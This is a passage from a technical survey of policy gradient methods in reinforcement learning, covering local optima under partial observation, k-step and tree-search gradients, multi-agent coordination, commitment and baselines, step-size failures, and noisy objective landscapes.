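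If the robot could tell the rooms apart, it would have a separate probability for each. Gradient descent would then raise the probability of staying in the right room, even while it kept the robot from leaving the left one. Once the probability of staying in the right room exceeded 3/4, moving there from the left would become worthwhile, and training would reach the best policy. With only one probability, the two rooms contribute gradients of opposite sign for θ, and the room where the robot spends 92% of its time determines the result.

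The policy class here is not closed under policy improvement, because the improvement step selects left in the left room and right in the right room, and no single θ gives that policy.

### Why the gradient misses a gain that takes several steps

DeWeese and Qu attribute this local optimum to a property of the policy gradient theorem. The Q-function measures the value of taking one action and then going back to the current policy, so it leaves out what would happen if the robot changed several actions in a row. They therefore call the gradient *myopic*.

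Their explanation uses the probabilities of different episodes. When θ is 0, the robot always goes left. If θ rises to a small number δ, the robot goes right at any particular step with probability δ. Because it draws each action independently, it goes right at two particular steps with probability δ² and at m particular steps with probability δ^m. If δ is one in a thousand, for example, δ² is one in a million. The derivative is the limit of the change in cost divided by δ as δ shrinks to zero. Episodes with a single choice of right still contribute in this limit, but those with two or more do not.

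In the two-room example, the episodes that drop out are the ones with a gain. The next table gives the extra cost, compared with staying put, when a robot in the left room chooses right several times in a row and then goes back to always choosing left.

| Consecutive choices of right | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.80 |
| 2 | +0.84 |
| 3 | +0.07 |
| 4 | −0.54 |
| Without end | −3.00 |

The trip starts to yield reward only when the robot chooses right four times in a row, which has a probability of about θ⁴ when θ is small. The gradient therefore accurately describes the effect of very small changes to the policy but contains no information about the large change that would help.

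Relying on one-step improvements does not by itself produce a bad local optimum. The policy gradient relies on them in unrestricted classes too, and it succeeds there if training covers the states well enough, because the policy can make each improvement without changing its behaviour in other states. In a restricted class, the same change may force harmful changes in states that share the parameter. One-step improvements can then run out while the policy is still far from good.

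### Following a sampled policy for k steps

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to change how the robot randomises. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in a given state. Ordinary randomisation amounts to drawing a new deterministic policy in every period. In their method, the robot follows each deterministic policy it draws for k periods before drawing again. The parameters are the probabilities of drawing each deterministic policy, and training adjusts them to reduce the cost of behaving this way.

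Write w(ρ) for the probability of drawing the deterministic policy ρ. The *k-step policy gradient* is

∇J_k = 1/(1 − γ^k) · E[ ∇ log w(ρ) · Q_k(s, ρ) ],

where Q_k(s, ρ) is the expected cost of following ρ for k periods from state s and then going back to drawing at random. The average runs over the states in which the robot makes a draw, and over the policies it draws there. With k = 1 this is the ordinary policy gradient. With a larger k, a small increase in w(ρ) adds episodes in which the robot follows ρ for k periods in a row, and these episodes now count in the derivative.

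The two-room robot has only two deterministic policies in its class, always left and always right, and θ becomes the probability of drawing the second. Repeating the earlier calculation in blocks of k periods gives

J_k(θ) = 5.4 + (3c − 4.2)θ − 3cθ², with c = 0.8^k/(1 − 0.8^k).

| k | Slope at θ = 0 | Starts that end at always left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.80 | θ below 0.325 |
| 2 | +1.13 | θ below 0.106 |
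| 3 | −1.05 | none |
| Very large | −4.20 | none |

At k = 3, the cost falls all the way from θ = 0 to θ = 1, so gradient descent reaches the best policy from every starting policy, including always left. DeWeese and Qu report the same threshold from their simulation. Three steps are enough, even though a trip from the left room yields a net gain only after four, because the robot sometimes starts in the right room, where it gains immediately. With very large k, the curve becomes a straight line because the first draw determines almost the whole episode.

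### The guarantee and its price

The general proof is based on that straight line. When k is large, the cost of the random behaviour is close to the average of the deterministic policies' costs, weighted by their probabilities. This average is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function has no bad local optima. Costs after the first k periods are discounted by a factor of γ^k or smaller, so the true cost differs from the average by at most an amount of order γ^k.

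The resulting theorem covers every local minimum and every policy with a zero gradient. If training stops at one of them, the expected cost of a deterministic policy drawn from the result exceeds the cost of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

8γ^k · g/(1 − γ),

where g is the largest possible size of a one-period cost. With a suitable step size, T updates of gradient descent add an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The distribution mismatch coefficient appears nowhere in the bound. Nor does the class have to contain a policy that is close to the best unrestricted one, which most earlier guarantees required.

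The bound is loose. For the two rooms, it equals 80 × 0.8^k, which first falls below the gap of 4.2 at k = 14, although k = 3 is enough to remove the trap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound requires k = 277, but k = 3 is still enough. Choosing k from the theorem would therefore take far more computation than this problem needs.

Choosing k by trial is difficult, as another of the paper's simulations shows. An agent starts in the middle of a row of seven squares. The left end gives a reward of 1 per period and the right end gives 20, but the two squares before the right end each give −3. Always moving left is a local optimum that earns about 7 in total, against 141 for always moving right. When the always-left agent tries k moves to the right, it loses 1.3 on average with k = 1, and the loss grows to 4.2 by k = 5. At k = 6 the agent gains 5.1, but trying k = 2 through 5 would have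 given no sign of this.

The method is also hard to scale because it needs one probability for each deterministic policy, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of observations. A robot with 10 distinguishable observations and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. DeWeese and Qu note that finding optimal policies under partial observation is intractable in general. Their theorem mostly shifts that difficulty to the number of probabilities. They suggest that a generative model could represent the distribution over policies, but they have not tested this.

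Estimating Q_k also takes computation. One run of k steps plus an estimate of the cost from the final state is enough in a predictable environment, but the algorithm has to average many runs in a random one. As k grows, the calculation approaches a full evaluation of every candidate policy, which is close to exhaustive search. The theory assumes that the costs and the rules for moving between states are known, and all the paper's simulations are small enough to check by hand or with a short program.

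A subtler limitation is that the theorem compares the result with the best *deterministic* policy in the class. In a restricted class, that policy can be much worse than a randomized one, although in unrestricted problems some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a constructed example, a robot vacuum cleaner is stuck in one of two corners that look the same to it. A left turn frees it from one corner and a right turn frees it from the other, while the wrong turn leaves it where it is. It receives a penalty of 1 in each period until it gets free, including the period in which it makes the correct turn. If both corners are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that always turns the same way has a total discounted penalty of 1 in one corner and 100 in the other, or 50.5 on average. A robot that chooses its turn by flipping a coin every period has an average penalty of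 about 2. The policy of always turning the same way satisfies the k-step guarantee, even though its average penalty is about 25 times as large.

### Looking ahead with tree search

A related method also extends the gradient beyond one step, but it searches over actions instead of whole policies. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces Q(s, a) in the update with the return the agent would earn if it took action a, chose the best possible actions for the next m steps, and then went back to its current policy. The problems in this paper have rewards, so higher is better again. With m = 0, the method is the ordinary policy gradient.

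They prove that every stationary point at depth m is also one at depth m − 1. Looking further ahead can therefore remove stationary points but not create new ones, so the worst remaining policy is at least as good as before. With unlimited depth, only globally optimal policies remain. The result holds even if the algorithm updates the policy only in the states that the agent currently visits, which matters in problems too large for the agent to visit every state. It is an open question whether some finite depth is always enough.

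The tree search depth needed depends on the problem. In their Ladder problem, an agent starts at one end of a row of five states and earns a reward only by moving right in the last one. If its initial policy is to always move left, it stays stuck at any depth up to 3. It succeeds at depth 4, the number of moves to the last state, and greater depth brings no further benefit. In a random ten-state problem where every state is easy to reach, the ordinary policy gradient does almost as well as tree search at any depth.

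The Tightrope problem shows a side effect of tree search. The agent has to pass through a state from which a correct move leads to a reward of 1 per period and a wrong move to a penalty of 10 per period. In a run with starting states spread over the whole problem, the ordinary policy gradient first learned to avoid that state, and its return rose steadily. Tree search steered the agent towards the state at once, before it had learned the correct move there, so the return fell for several updates. It then climbed to the optimum well before the ordinary policy gradient did. The dip is harmless in a simulator, but a physical machine trained this way would actually suffer the penalties.

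All of these traps come from states that the agent fails to visit. Koren and colleagues assume that the policy can set its action probabilities separately in each state, so their theorem does not extend to restricted policy classes. There is also reason to expect problems from applying their method to such classes, because the search picks the best action in each future state, including states that the agent will be unable to tell apart when it arrives.

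For example, suppose a robot can turn left for a guaranteed reward of 1, or turn right and enter one of two equally likely corridors that it can't tell apart. In one corridor, a left turn earns 10 and a right turn loses 100. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The search chooses the correct turn in each corridor, so it assigns the first right turn a value of 10. But the robot has to guess, and it loses 45 on average whichever way it turns. An update based on the search would therefore make the robot more likely to turn right at the start. The k-step gradient avoids this mistake because it evaluates only policies that the robot can carry out.

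### Partial observation

The two-room robot is an extreme case of *partial observation*, in which the policy depends on an observation that several states may share. The robot receives the same observation in both rooms. Real systems usually observe more, but not everything. For example, a camera does not show what is behind a wall, and a medical record omits much of a patient's condition. A policy that uses only the current observation has to treat all states that share that observation alike, so its policy class has the same kind of restriction as the robot's, which has a single parameter θ.

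*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient can vanish at a poor policy for this reason. In its example, an agent steers a hidden state between three positions, left, middle and right, and the return is the long-run share of time the state spends at the two ends. The "left" action moves the state one position left, or keeps it in place if it is already at the left end. The "right" action does the same in the other direction. If the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2, the state spends a third of its time in each position, so the return is 2/3.

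The gradient at this policy is exactly zero. Choosing "left" more often helps when the hidden state is at the left end and hurts equally when it is at the right end, and the agent can't tell which state it is in, so the effects cancel. But choosing "left" a quarter of the time would raise the return to 10/13, or about 0.77, and always choosing the same action would raise it to 1.

However, this is a weak example of a trap, because the even mixture has the lowest return of any policy in the class, and the return rises in both directions from it. Training with exact gradients would stay at the even mixture if it started there, as a softmax policy with equal parameters does, but any noise in the gradient estimate would start it moving towards one of the two good ends.

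A simulation by DeWeese and Qu has a stationary point that is harder to leave. Two agents move along a corridor with a wall between them, and each has three positions. Together they earn 5 per period if both stay next to the wall and 18 if both stay at the outer ends. If they leave the positions next to the wall, they lose 25 in that period. The agents can observe each other only when both are next to the wall, so elsewhere each must choose its action based only on its own position.

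There are 576 joint deterministic policies. Going to the wall and staying there earns about 42 in total, while going to the outer ends earns about 152. In a numerical check starting from the policy of going to the wall, no one-step switch to any of the 576 policies raised the return on average. Training episodes started in all nine combinations of positions, so poor coverage cannot explain the result. The k-step gradient begins to favour the outer ends at k = 7.

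### Agents that learn separately

Several agents can face the same problem even when each of them observes everything. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show this with two cooperating agents and a single state. Each agent chooses action a or action b. Both agents receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. If the first agent chooses a with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected reward is

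J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is the same formula as for the forgetful robot at the two junctions, except that the reward is 2 instead of 10. One agent making two decisions without memory has the same difficulty as two agents making one decision each, because in both cases the policy cannot coordinate the two decisions, so their probabilities multiply.

Training from small values of p and q therefore ends at the worse outcome here too. With small steps, every start with p + q below 2/3 (two ninths of all possible starts) leads to both agents always choosing b, with a reward of 1. If one agent switches to a while the other still chooses b, they only produce a mismatch.

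If a single controller chose both actions together, it could assign a probability to each of the four combinations. The expected reward would be twice the probability that both actions are a, plus the probability that both are b. This is linear in the four probabilities, so there would be no bad local optimum. The rewards, actions and information are the same in both versions, so the bad local optimum comes entirely from requiring the two agents to randomise independently.

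The *Nash gap*, which researchers often measure in multi-agent systems, also fails to reveal the problem. It is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. When both agents choose b, the Nash gap is zero, although the reward is half of what they could earn. Zhang, Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, one can expect only this one-agent-at-a-time optimality from agents that learn separately. They also prove that a strong enough entropy bonus restores convergence to a global optimum, though only of the objective that includes the bonus.

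Lack of coordination between agents and over time can occur together. In another simulation by DeWeese and Qu, two agents each hold the number 0 or 1 and see only their own. They earn 3 per period when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and each agent loses 5 whenever it changes its number. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the paper's starting probabilities, always choosing 0 earns 24.2 in total and always choosing 1 earns 95.8.

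Suppose both agents hold 0 and always choose it. If one of them chooses 1 for a single period, their total return falls by 12.5. If both choose 1 for a single period, it still falls by 12, because they are penalised for two changes at once and for two more when they change back. Joint control is therefore not enough in this problem. The agents have to switch together and keep choosing 1, which the k-step gradient starts to favour at k = 3.

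The agents need this coordination only during training, when a shared random draw determines which pair of policies they follow for the next k periods. After training, each agent keeps its own policy from the chosen pair and acts on its own number, without communicating with the other.

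## Vanishing gradients and premature commitment

Training can also stall at a poor policy even when the objective has no bad local optimum. One common cause is that the gradient towards a better policy is so small that following it takes an impractical number of updates. Another is that, when the gradient is estimated from sampled episodes, the policy settles on one action so quickly that it stops sampling better ones.

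### Rewards that need many correct choices in a row

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row, and it makes each one with probability 1/4. It earns the reward about once in 10¹² episodes, or once in 35,000 years at one episode per second. All the other episodes have a return of zero, so the gradient estimated from them is zero. The exact gradient is positive but tiny. If the reward is 1, the slope with respect to each of the 20 probabilities is (1/4)¹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹².

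Agarwal and colleagues prove a more general result for a chain of H + 2 states. The agent starts at one end, and only one of its four actions moves it forward. It earns a reward of 1 per step at the far end and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), which is high enough for the distant reward to matter. The policy's parameters are its action probabilities.

If a policy moves forward with a probability between 0 and 1/4 in every state and the chain is long enough, the magnitude of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the optimality gap is at least about H/8. For H = 1,000, the gradient's magnitude is below 10⁻¹¹⁹ and the gap is at least 125. A computer that stores numbers to 16 significant digits would lose such a small update to rounding, even if it calculated the gradient exactly.

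The second derivatives are also below 10⁻¹¹⁹, and in longer chains a similar bound applies to higher-order derivatives. Methods that escape saddle points by following upward curvature therefore have almost no curvature to use.

The chain is difficult for policy gradient methods, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods such as E³ and R-MAX, which deliberately explore unfamiliar states, need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the chain's length. The example also depends on starting every episode at the same end, which makes the distribution mismatch coefficient infinite.

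### How delay compounds from state to state

If gradients are exact and training episodes start in every state, training is guaranteed to take polynomial time when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. A softmax policy is guaranteed only to reach the optimum eventually, because the factor π(a|s) keeps the gradient small for rarely chosen actions. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that reaching it could take exponentially long.

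A constructed example shows how the delay arises. A robot at a doorway can stop for a reward of 0.5 or go on into the next room. Going on is worth 0 until the robot learns to clean that room, at update 1,000, and 1 afterwards. Until then, stopping is the better choice, so training with exact gradients and a step size of 1 lowers the probability of going on from 1/2 to about 0.001.

After update 1,000, going on is the better choice, but the updates are now tiny because the robot almost never goes on. The parameters retrace their path at the same speed, so the robot needs another 1,000 updates to get back to a probability of 1/2. It therefore starts to benefit from the later skill only after 2,000 updates, twice as long as it took to learn it.

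In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) build a problem in which such delays compound. Its main part is a chain of states. In each state, the agent can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue towards a reward of about 1 at the end of the chain. Stopping is better until the agent has learned to act well in later states. The states at the end exist in many copies, and the agent rarely visits each one, so even the first step of learning takes a number of updates proportional to the total number of states.

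Adding a third action can make the delay grow faster than doubling. This action usually stops the agent with a reward of about 0.5, but has a small chance of moving it two places ahead. Suppose the agent needs t updates to learn what to do two places ahead. Ignoring constant factors, the probability of going on in the current state has fallen to about 1/t by then. The third action becomes better than stopping, while going on still looks worse because the agent has not yet learned what to do one place ahead. The policy therefore shifts to the third action, and the probability of going on falls to about 1/t^1.5. Recovering takes about t^1.5 updates.

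If the first of these states took 1,000 updates and the constants were all 1, the delays would grow as follows:

| Position in the chain | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| First state | 1,000 |
| Two places earlier | 32,000 |
| Four places earlier | 5.6 million |
| Six places earlier | 13 billion |
| Eight places earlier | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The length of the chain is proportional to the *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. With N states and step size η, Li and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient can need at least

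(c₁/η) · N^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the optimality gap, averaged over all states, down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent of N itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon, so the training time is super-exponential.

This happens even though the gradients are exact, training starts in every state with equal probability, the initial policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and no state has more than three actions. The distribution mismatch coefficient is at most N, so poor coverage of the states does not explain the result.

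The theorem requires a discount factor above 0.96, a step size below (1 − γ)²/5 and a very large number of states. Li and colleagues omit the constants from the theorem's statement because they consider them uninformative, but the values in their proof imply more than 10⁴⁰ states. The theorem therefore does not predict training time on practical problems, but it does rule out any general guarantee that plain softmax policy gradient is fast, even with exact gradients and good coverage.

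### Faster training with exact gradients

One remedy is to stop action probabilities from becoming too small. Agarwal and colleagues do this by adding a *log barrier* term to the objective, equal to λ times the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions. This term goes to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero. With K actions, its gradient raises the parameter of every action whose probability is below 1/K.

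When an action has a positive advantage and a probability below 1/K, the gradients of the return and the regularizer both point upwards. They cannot cancel, so training cannot converge there. Agarwal and colleagues show that once the length of the total gradient is below λ/(2NK), every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2K), or 1/6 with three actions.

The resulting policy is within 2λD/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. A smaller λ reduces this error but weakens the barrier. With λ set in proportion to the desired gap ε, the number of updates is at most

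320 N²K²D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

which is polynomial in every quantity. The guarantee requires exact gradients and training episodes that start in every state.

Designers more often use an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping action choices random. Entropy measures this randomness, from zero for a deterministic choice to log K for a uniform choice among K actions. Because entropy stays finite, the bonus discourages tiny probabilities much less strongly than the log barrier does. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the bonus guarantees polynomial training time and suspected that it may not.

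The natural policy gradient also avoids the problem, because its updates leave out the factor π(a|s). The logit of a rare action with a high advantage therefore rises as quickly as that of a common action with the same advantage. On the problem of Li and colleagues with γ = 0.99 and rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the bound from Agarwal and colleagues guarantees the same accuracy in fewer than 600,000 updates.

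### Never trying the better action

The natural policy gradient loses this advantage when it is estimated from samples, because the agent then observes only the rewards of the actions it tries. If each trial of a worse action makes the agent less likely to try anything else, it may never discover the better one.

Suppose an agent has two actions and starts with a probability of 1/2 of trying the better one. If this probability halves after every trial of the worse action, the chance that the agent never tries the better action is

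(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29.

If the probability instead falls as 1/(t + 1), where t counts the trials, the chance of never trying the better action in the first n trials is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which goes to zero. In general, an agent can miss an action forever only if the probabilities of trying it on successive trials add up to a finite number.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to compare algorithms on one-step problems with positive rewards. When the agent tries action a and earns r(a), the algorithms estimate the reward of a as r(a)/π(a) and the reward of every other action as zero. These estimates are correct on average, because dividing by π(a) makes up for the trials in which the agent chooses another action.

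With these estimates, a trial of action a changes its own parameter by

- η r(a)/π(a) under the natural policy gradient, and
- η r(a)(1 − π(a)) under plain softmax policy gradient.

The first amount is never smaller than η r(a), so if the agent keeps choosing a, the probability of choosing anything else falls exponentially. The second amount shrinks as π(a) approaches 1, so the probability of choosing anything else falls only in proportion to 1/t.

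For example, suppose the worse action earns a reward of 0.7, the better one earns 1, the step size is 1 and the agent starts by choosing at random. Under the natural policy gradient, the agent has about a one in three chance of never trying the better action. Under plain softmax policy gradient, it has less than a 1% chance of not trying the better action in the first 1,000 trials, and that chance goes to zero as the trials continue.

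Mei and colleagues define an algorithm's *committal rate* for an action a as the supremum of the powers α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the agent tries a at every step t. The rate is 1 for softmax policy gradient and infinite for the natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action in the long run only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

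A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. Even softmax policy gradient can get stuck for a very long time. If the step size in the example above is 7 instead of 1, the first trial of the worse action reduces the probability of the better one to less than 1%. The agent then has about a 16% chance of not trying the better action in its first million trials.

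### How baselines affect commitment

A *baseline* is a number that an algorithm subtracts from Q or from the reward before an update. Researchers usually choose it to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that it also affects which policy the agent ends up with.

With a baseline b, trying action a makes it more likely if its reward r(a) is above b and less likely if r(a) is below b. A low baseline therefore reinforces almost every action the agent tries, including bad ones. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. A high baseline makes most actions less likely after the agent tries them, so it keeps trying alternatives.

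In one experiment, an agent trained with the natural policy gradient chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Even the worse action earned more than the baseline, so each time the agent tried it, the agent became more likely to choose it again. Across three increasing step sizes, the share of 100 runs that ended at the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. Larger steps also made the agent settle on an action sooner.

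Noise alone does not explain this. The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, so a baseline 0.5 above the one with the lowest variance gives exactly as much noise as a baseline 0.5 below it. Chung and colleagues compared such pairs on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best action less than 1% of the time and the worst one 88% of the time. They ran each baseline 15 times:

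| Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline | some runs ended at the action worth 0.7 |
| Minimum-variance baseline | some runs ended at the action worth 0.7 |
| 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline | all runs ended at the best action |
| Value function V | all runs ended at the best action |

The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it is sometimes below 0.7, the reward for the second-best action. When it is, trying that action makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Chung and colleagues prove that, on this problem, the natural policy gradient with this baseline has a positive probability of settling on a worse action. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.85, guarantees convergence to the best action even though the gradient estimates are noisier. This is because trying the best action makes it more likely, and trying either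 of the others makes that action less likely. However, setting such a baseline requires already knowing a great deal about the solution.

The value function is a more practical baseline. When it is exact, an action's advantage shrinks to zero as its probability approaches 1, so repeatedly sampling that action cannot reduce the probability of the alternatives faster than about 1/t. This lowers the natural policy gradient's committal rate for suboptimal actions to at most 1. Real algorithms must estimate the value function, and an estimate that is too low makes them commit too quickly again.

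Chung and colleagues also tested a longer task, in which an agent moves through four rooms on a 10 × 10 grid. The two rooms next to the starting room contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contains one worth 1. They computed the Q-function exactly, so the noise came only from sampling which states and actions to update. Lower baselines made the policy less random sooner and often led to lower returns. When the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but their policies remained too random to reach the best possible return. The proofs cover only one-step problems, so the evidence for this longer task is experimental.

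### The trade-off between speed and reliability

To converge quickly, an algorithm has to commit quickly to the best action. If it can't tell the best action from the others, it will commit just as quickly to a worse action that it happens to try several times in a row. Mei and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, an algorithm cannot both be certain to reach the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. The conditions are that the algorithm has the same committal rate for the best action and at least one worse action, and that repeatedly trying the best action is the surest way to make it likely.

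| Method on a one-step problem | Gap with exact gradients | Committal rate for worse actions | Result when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | shrinks as 1/t | 1 | converges to the best action |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | shrinks exponentially | infinite | may settle on any action |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline between the two highest rewards | shrinks exponentially | 0 | converges to the best action |

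The last method avoids the trade-off because its baseline contains information the agent could not have obtained as quickly from its own samples. Mei and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could avoid the trade-off without outside information.

They suggest that the trade-off explains why practical algorithms such as PPO, which build on the natural policy gradient, perform very differently from one random seed to another. This is plausible but not established. Their analysis assumes that each action always earns the same reward, and the proof that the natural policy gradient can fail assumes no baseline. PPO subtracts an estimate of V and removes the incentive for large policy changes on each batch of experience, and both slow commitment.

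As a remedy, Mei and colleagues also propose training several policies independently with the natural policy gradient and keeping the best. For the best run to converge exponentially fast with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of runs only has to grow in proportion to log(1/δ). The constant of proportionality depends on how likely a single run is to succeed, which the designer usually doesn't know. The runs also have to be independent, and the designer needs a reliable way to tell which policy is best.

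Chung and colleagues suggest having the agent collect data with a separate policy that tries every action often enough, rather than with the policy it is training. The algorithm divides each reward by the agent's probability of choosing that action, which keeps the gradient estimate correct on average. On one-step problems with a single best action, this method guarantees convergence for any bounded baseline, even if the rewards are noisy.

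The condition is that t times the square of the smallest action probability at step t grows without limit. A fixed minimum of 1% satisfies this, and so does a minimum that falls as 1/t^0.4, but one that falls as 1/√t does not. The agent therefore has to keep trying actions long after they start to look bad. This does little harm in a simulator but may be unacceptable for a physical machine.

### Step size and loss of randomness

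Experiments with longer tasks also connect failure with early commitment. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to move around a square with two goals. The nearer goal gave a reward of 1 and the farther one a reward of 10, with a penalty of 0.01 per time step. The paper tested 800 randomly chosen step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, and each run had up to 100,000 episodes to find a nearly optimal policy.

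With REINFORCE and a softmax policy, a step size below the best value usually slowed training but still led to a good policy. Above the best value, training time rose sharply and many runs failed. These problems often began just above the best value, so a designer who aims for the fastest training risks choosing a step size that is slightly too large.

Large steps might fail because they overshoot and make the policy worse. To check this, Jordan and colleagues recorded the return and the policy's entropy throughout training. Both successful and failed runs sometimes overshot, but the policy could recover as long as its entropy stayed high. The failed runs had low entropy and a flat return. Larger steps also made entropy fall faster, which supports the view that these agents stopped exploring too early.

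However, low entropy did not always mean failure. In some successful runs, entropy also fell quickly because the agent had committed to the better goal. PPO had the same cliff, although with neural networks its final entropy fell and then rose as the step size increased, before dropping suddenly at the cliff. Some neural-network policies also failed with small step sizes, especially in versions of the task where the agent chose its movements from a continuous range. Jordan and colleagues have no explanation for these failures.

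### Escaping near-deterministic policies

A more recent method changes the gradient so that a policy can recover more easily after it has committed to a worse action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, begin with the reason why plain softmax policy gradient is slow to recover. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy takes the second one 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.893. The second action is slightly better than this average, because the rare trials of the worst action pull the average down. Its parameter therefore rises, and it rises faster than that of the best action:

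| Reward | Probability | Plain gradient | Gradient without negative-advantage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +0.0011 | +0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.0069 | −0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.0079 | −0.0001 |

The last column shows the effect of the simplest form of their change. The gradient is a sum of terms, one for each action. The term for a bad action lowers that action's parameter and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so nearly all of the increase goes to the action that already dominates. Without this term, the best action's parameter rises and the dominant action's falls.

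The full method gives each term a weight between 0 and 1 instead of removing some terms. The weight depends on the action's advantage multiplied by −log π(a), a product that Mei and Osband call *delight*. The weight is close to zero for an action that is bad and rare. With the temperature set to 1, an action with an advantage of −0.8 and a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.02. A rare action with a positive advantage gets a weight above 1/2.

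In one of their examples with the same three rewards, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Plain softmax policy gradient first moves towards the second action, because that action's parameter rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. It then needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. The weighted gradient reaches the best action more directly and much sooner.

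For the version that removes the negative terms, Mei and Osband prove a bound on the escape time. Let j be the dominant action, π₀ the starting policy, Δ the difference in reward between the best action and j, and ε the total probability that π₀ gives to actions other than j. With K actions, the time is at most

4K/(Δε) · log(π₀(j)/π₀(best)).

The bound applies if ε is small enough and the best action has at least 1/K of the remaining probability. It covers the time until the best action becomes as likely as j or the policy leaves the region where these conditions hold, whichever comes first. Mei and Osband call this logarithmic escape because the bound grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. But the bound also contains the factor 1/ε, so it becomes more than ten times larger if the starting policy is ten times closer to deterministic. The method stops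 bad actions from strengthening the dominant one, but the best action still gains probability slowly while it is rare.

Mei and Osband also prove that their method converges to an optimal policy when every state has its own parameters. These proofs use exact advantages, so they do not show that the method prevents an agent from committing too early when it learns from samples. The guarantee also fails when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a counterexample, the advantages in different states conflict, and training can stop at a suboptimal policy that still chooses actions at random. On one-step tasks built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a neural network trained with this method nevertheless recovered from bad starting policies faster than one trained with the plain gradient.

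## How noise reshapes the objective for neural-network policies

A neural-network policy can have thousands or millions of parameters, each affecting the action probabilities in many states. We can't work out the stationary points of its expected return by hand, as we did for the small examples, so researchers measure the objective at selected parameter values. These measurements have sampling error because each one averages a limited number of episodes. Randomness in the policy's actions also changes the objective itself, and can remove a local optimum or change which policy is best.

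### Slices, paths and gradient estimates

Researchers plot a *slice* of the objective by shifting a trained policy's parameters step by step along one or two chosen directions and measuring the return at each point. The directions may be random or may be updates that the training algorithm would make. Researchers can also compare two trained policies by measuring the return along the straight line between their parameters and looking for a valley of low return.

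Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, added a test that uses many random directions. For a policy with parameters θ, a direction d of length 1 and a step α, they measure the return J at θ + αd and at θ − αd. If the objective is roughly quadratic at this scale, then

J(θ + αd) − J(θ − αd) = 2α × (slope along d)

J(θ + αd) + J(θ − αd) − 2J(θ) = α² × (curvature along d).

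If both shifts lower the return in every sampled direction, the policy is probably at a local optimum. If neither shift changes the return, the region is flat.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the accuracy of gradient estimates in PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots. It compared estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the number used in standard implementations, with a reference gradient computed from ten million. The agents kept improving even though the estimates matched the reference poorly, especially on harder tasks and later in training. The correlation between the estimates and the reference was sometimes zero or negative.

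The same team plotted slices of the objective for a humanoid robot, which looked jagged when each point averaged few episodes and fairly smooth when each averaged many. Sampling error alone can cause this difference. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500, an average of 4 episodes is typically off by 250, and an average of 10,000 by only 5.

PPO and TRPO optimize the return indirectly, through a *surrogate objective* that uses the last policy's episodes to predict how a changed policy would perform. In experiments, slices of the surrogate resembled slices of the return early in training. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return, and for PPO this remained true even with far more samples. A run can therefore stop improving while still far from a local optimum of the return.

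### Sudden failures near good policies

The return can be jagged even without sampling error. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) removed that error by using deterministic policies in a deterministic simulator and starting every episode from the same state. The return still jumped between neighbouring parameter settings. This is compatible with the smooth slices of Ilyas and colleagues, because averaging over many varied episodes can hide jumps in the return of each one.

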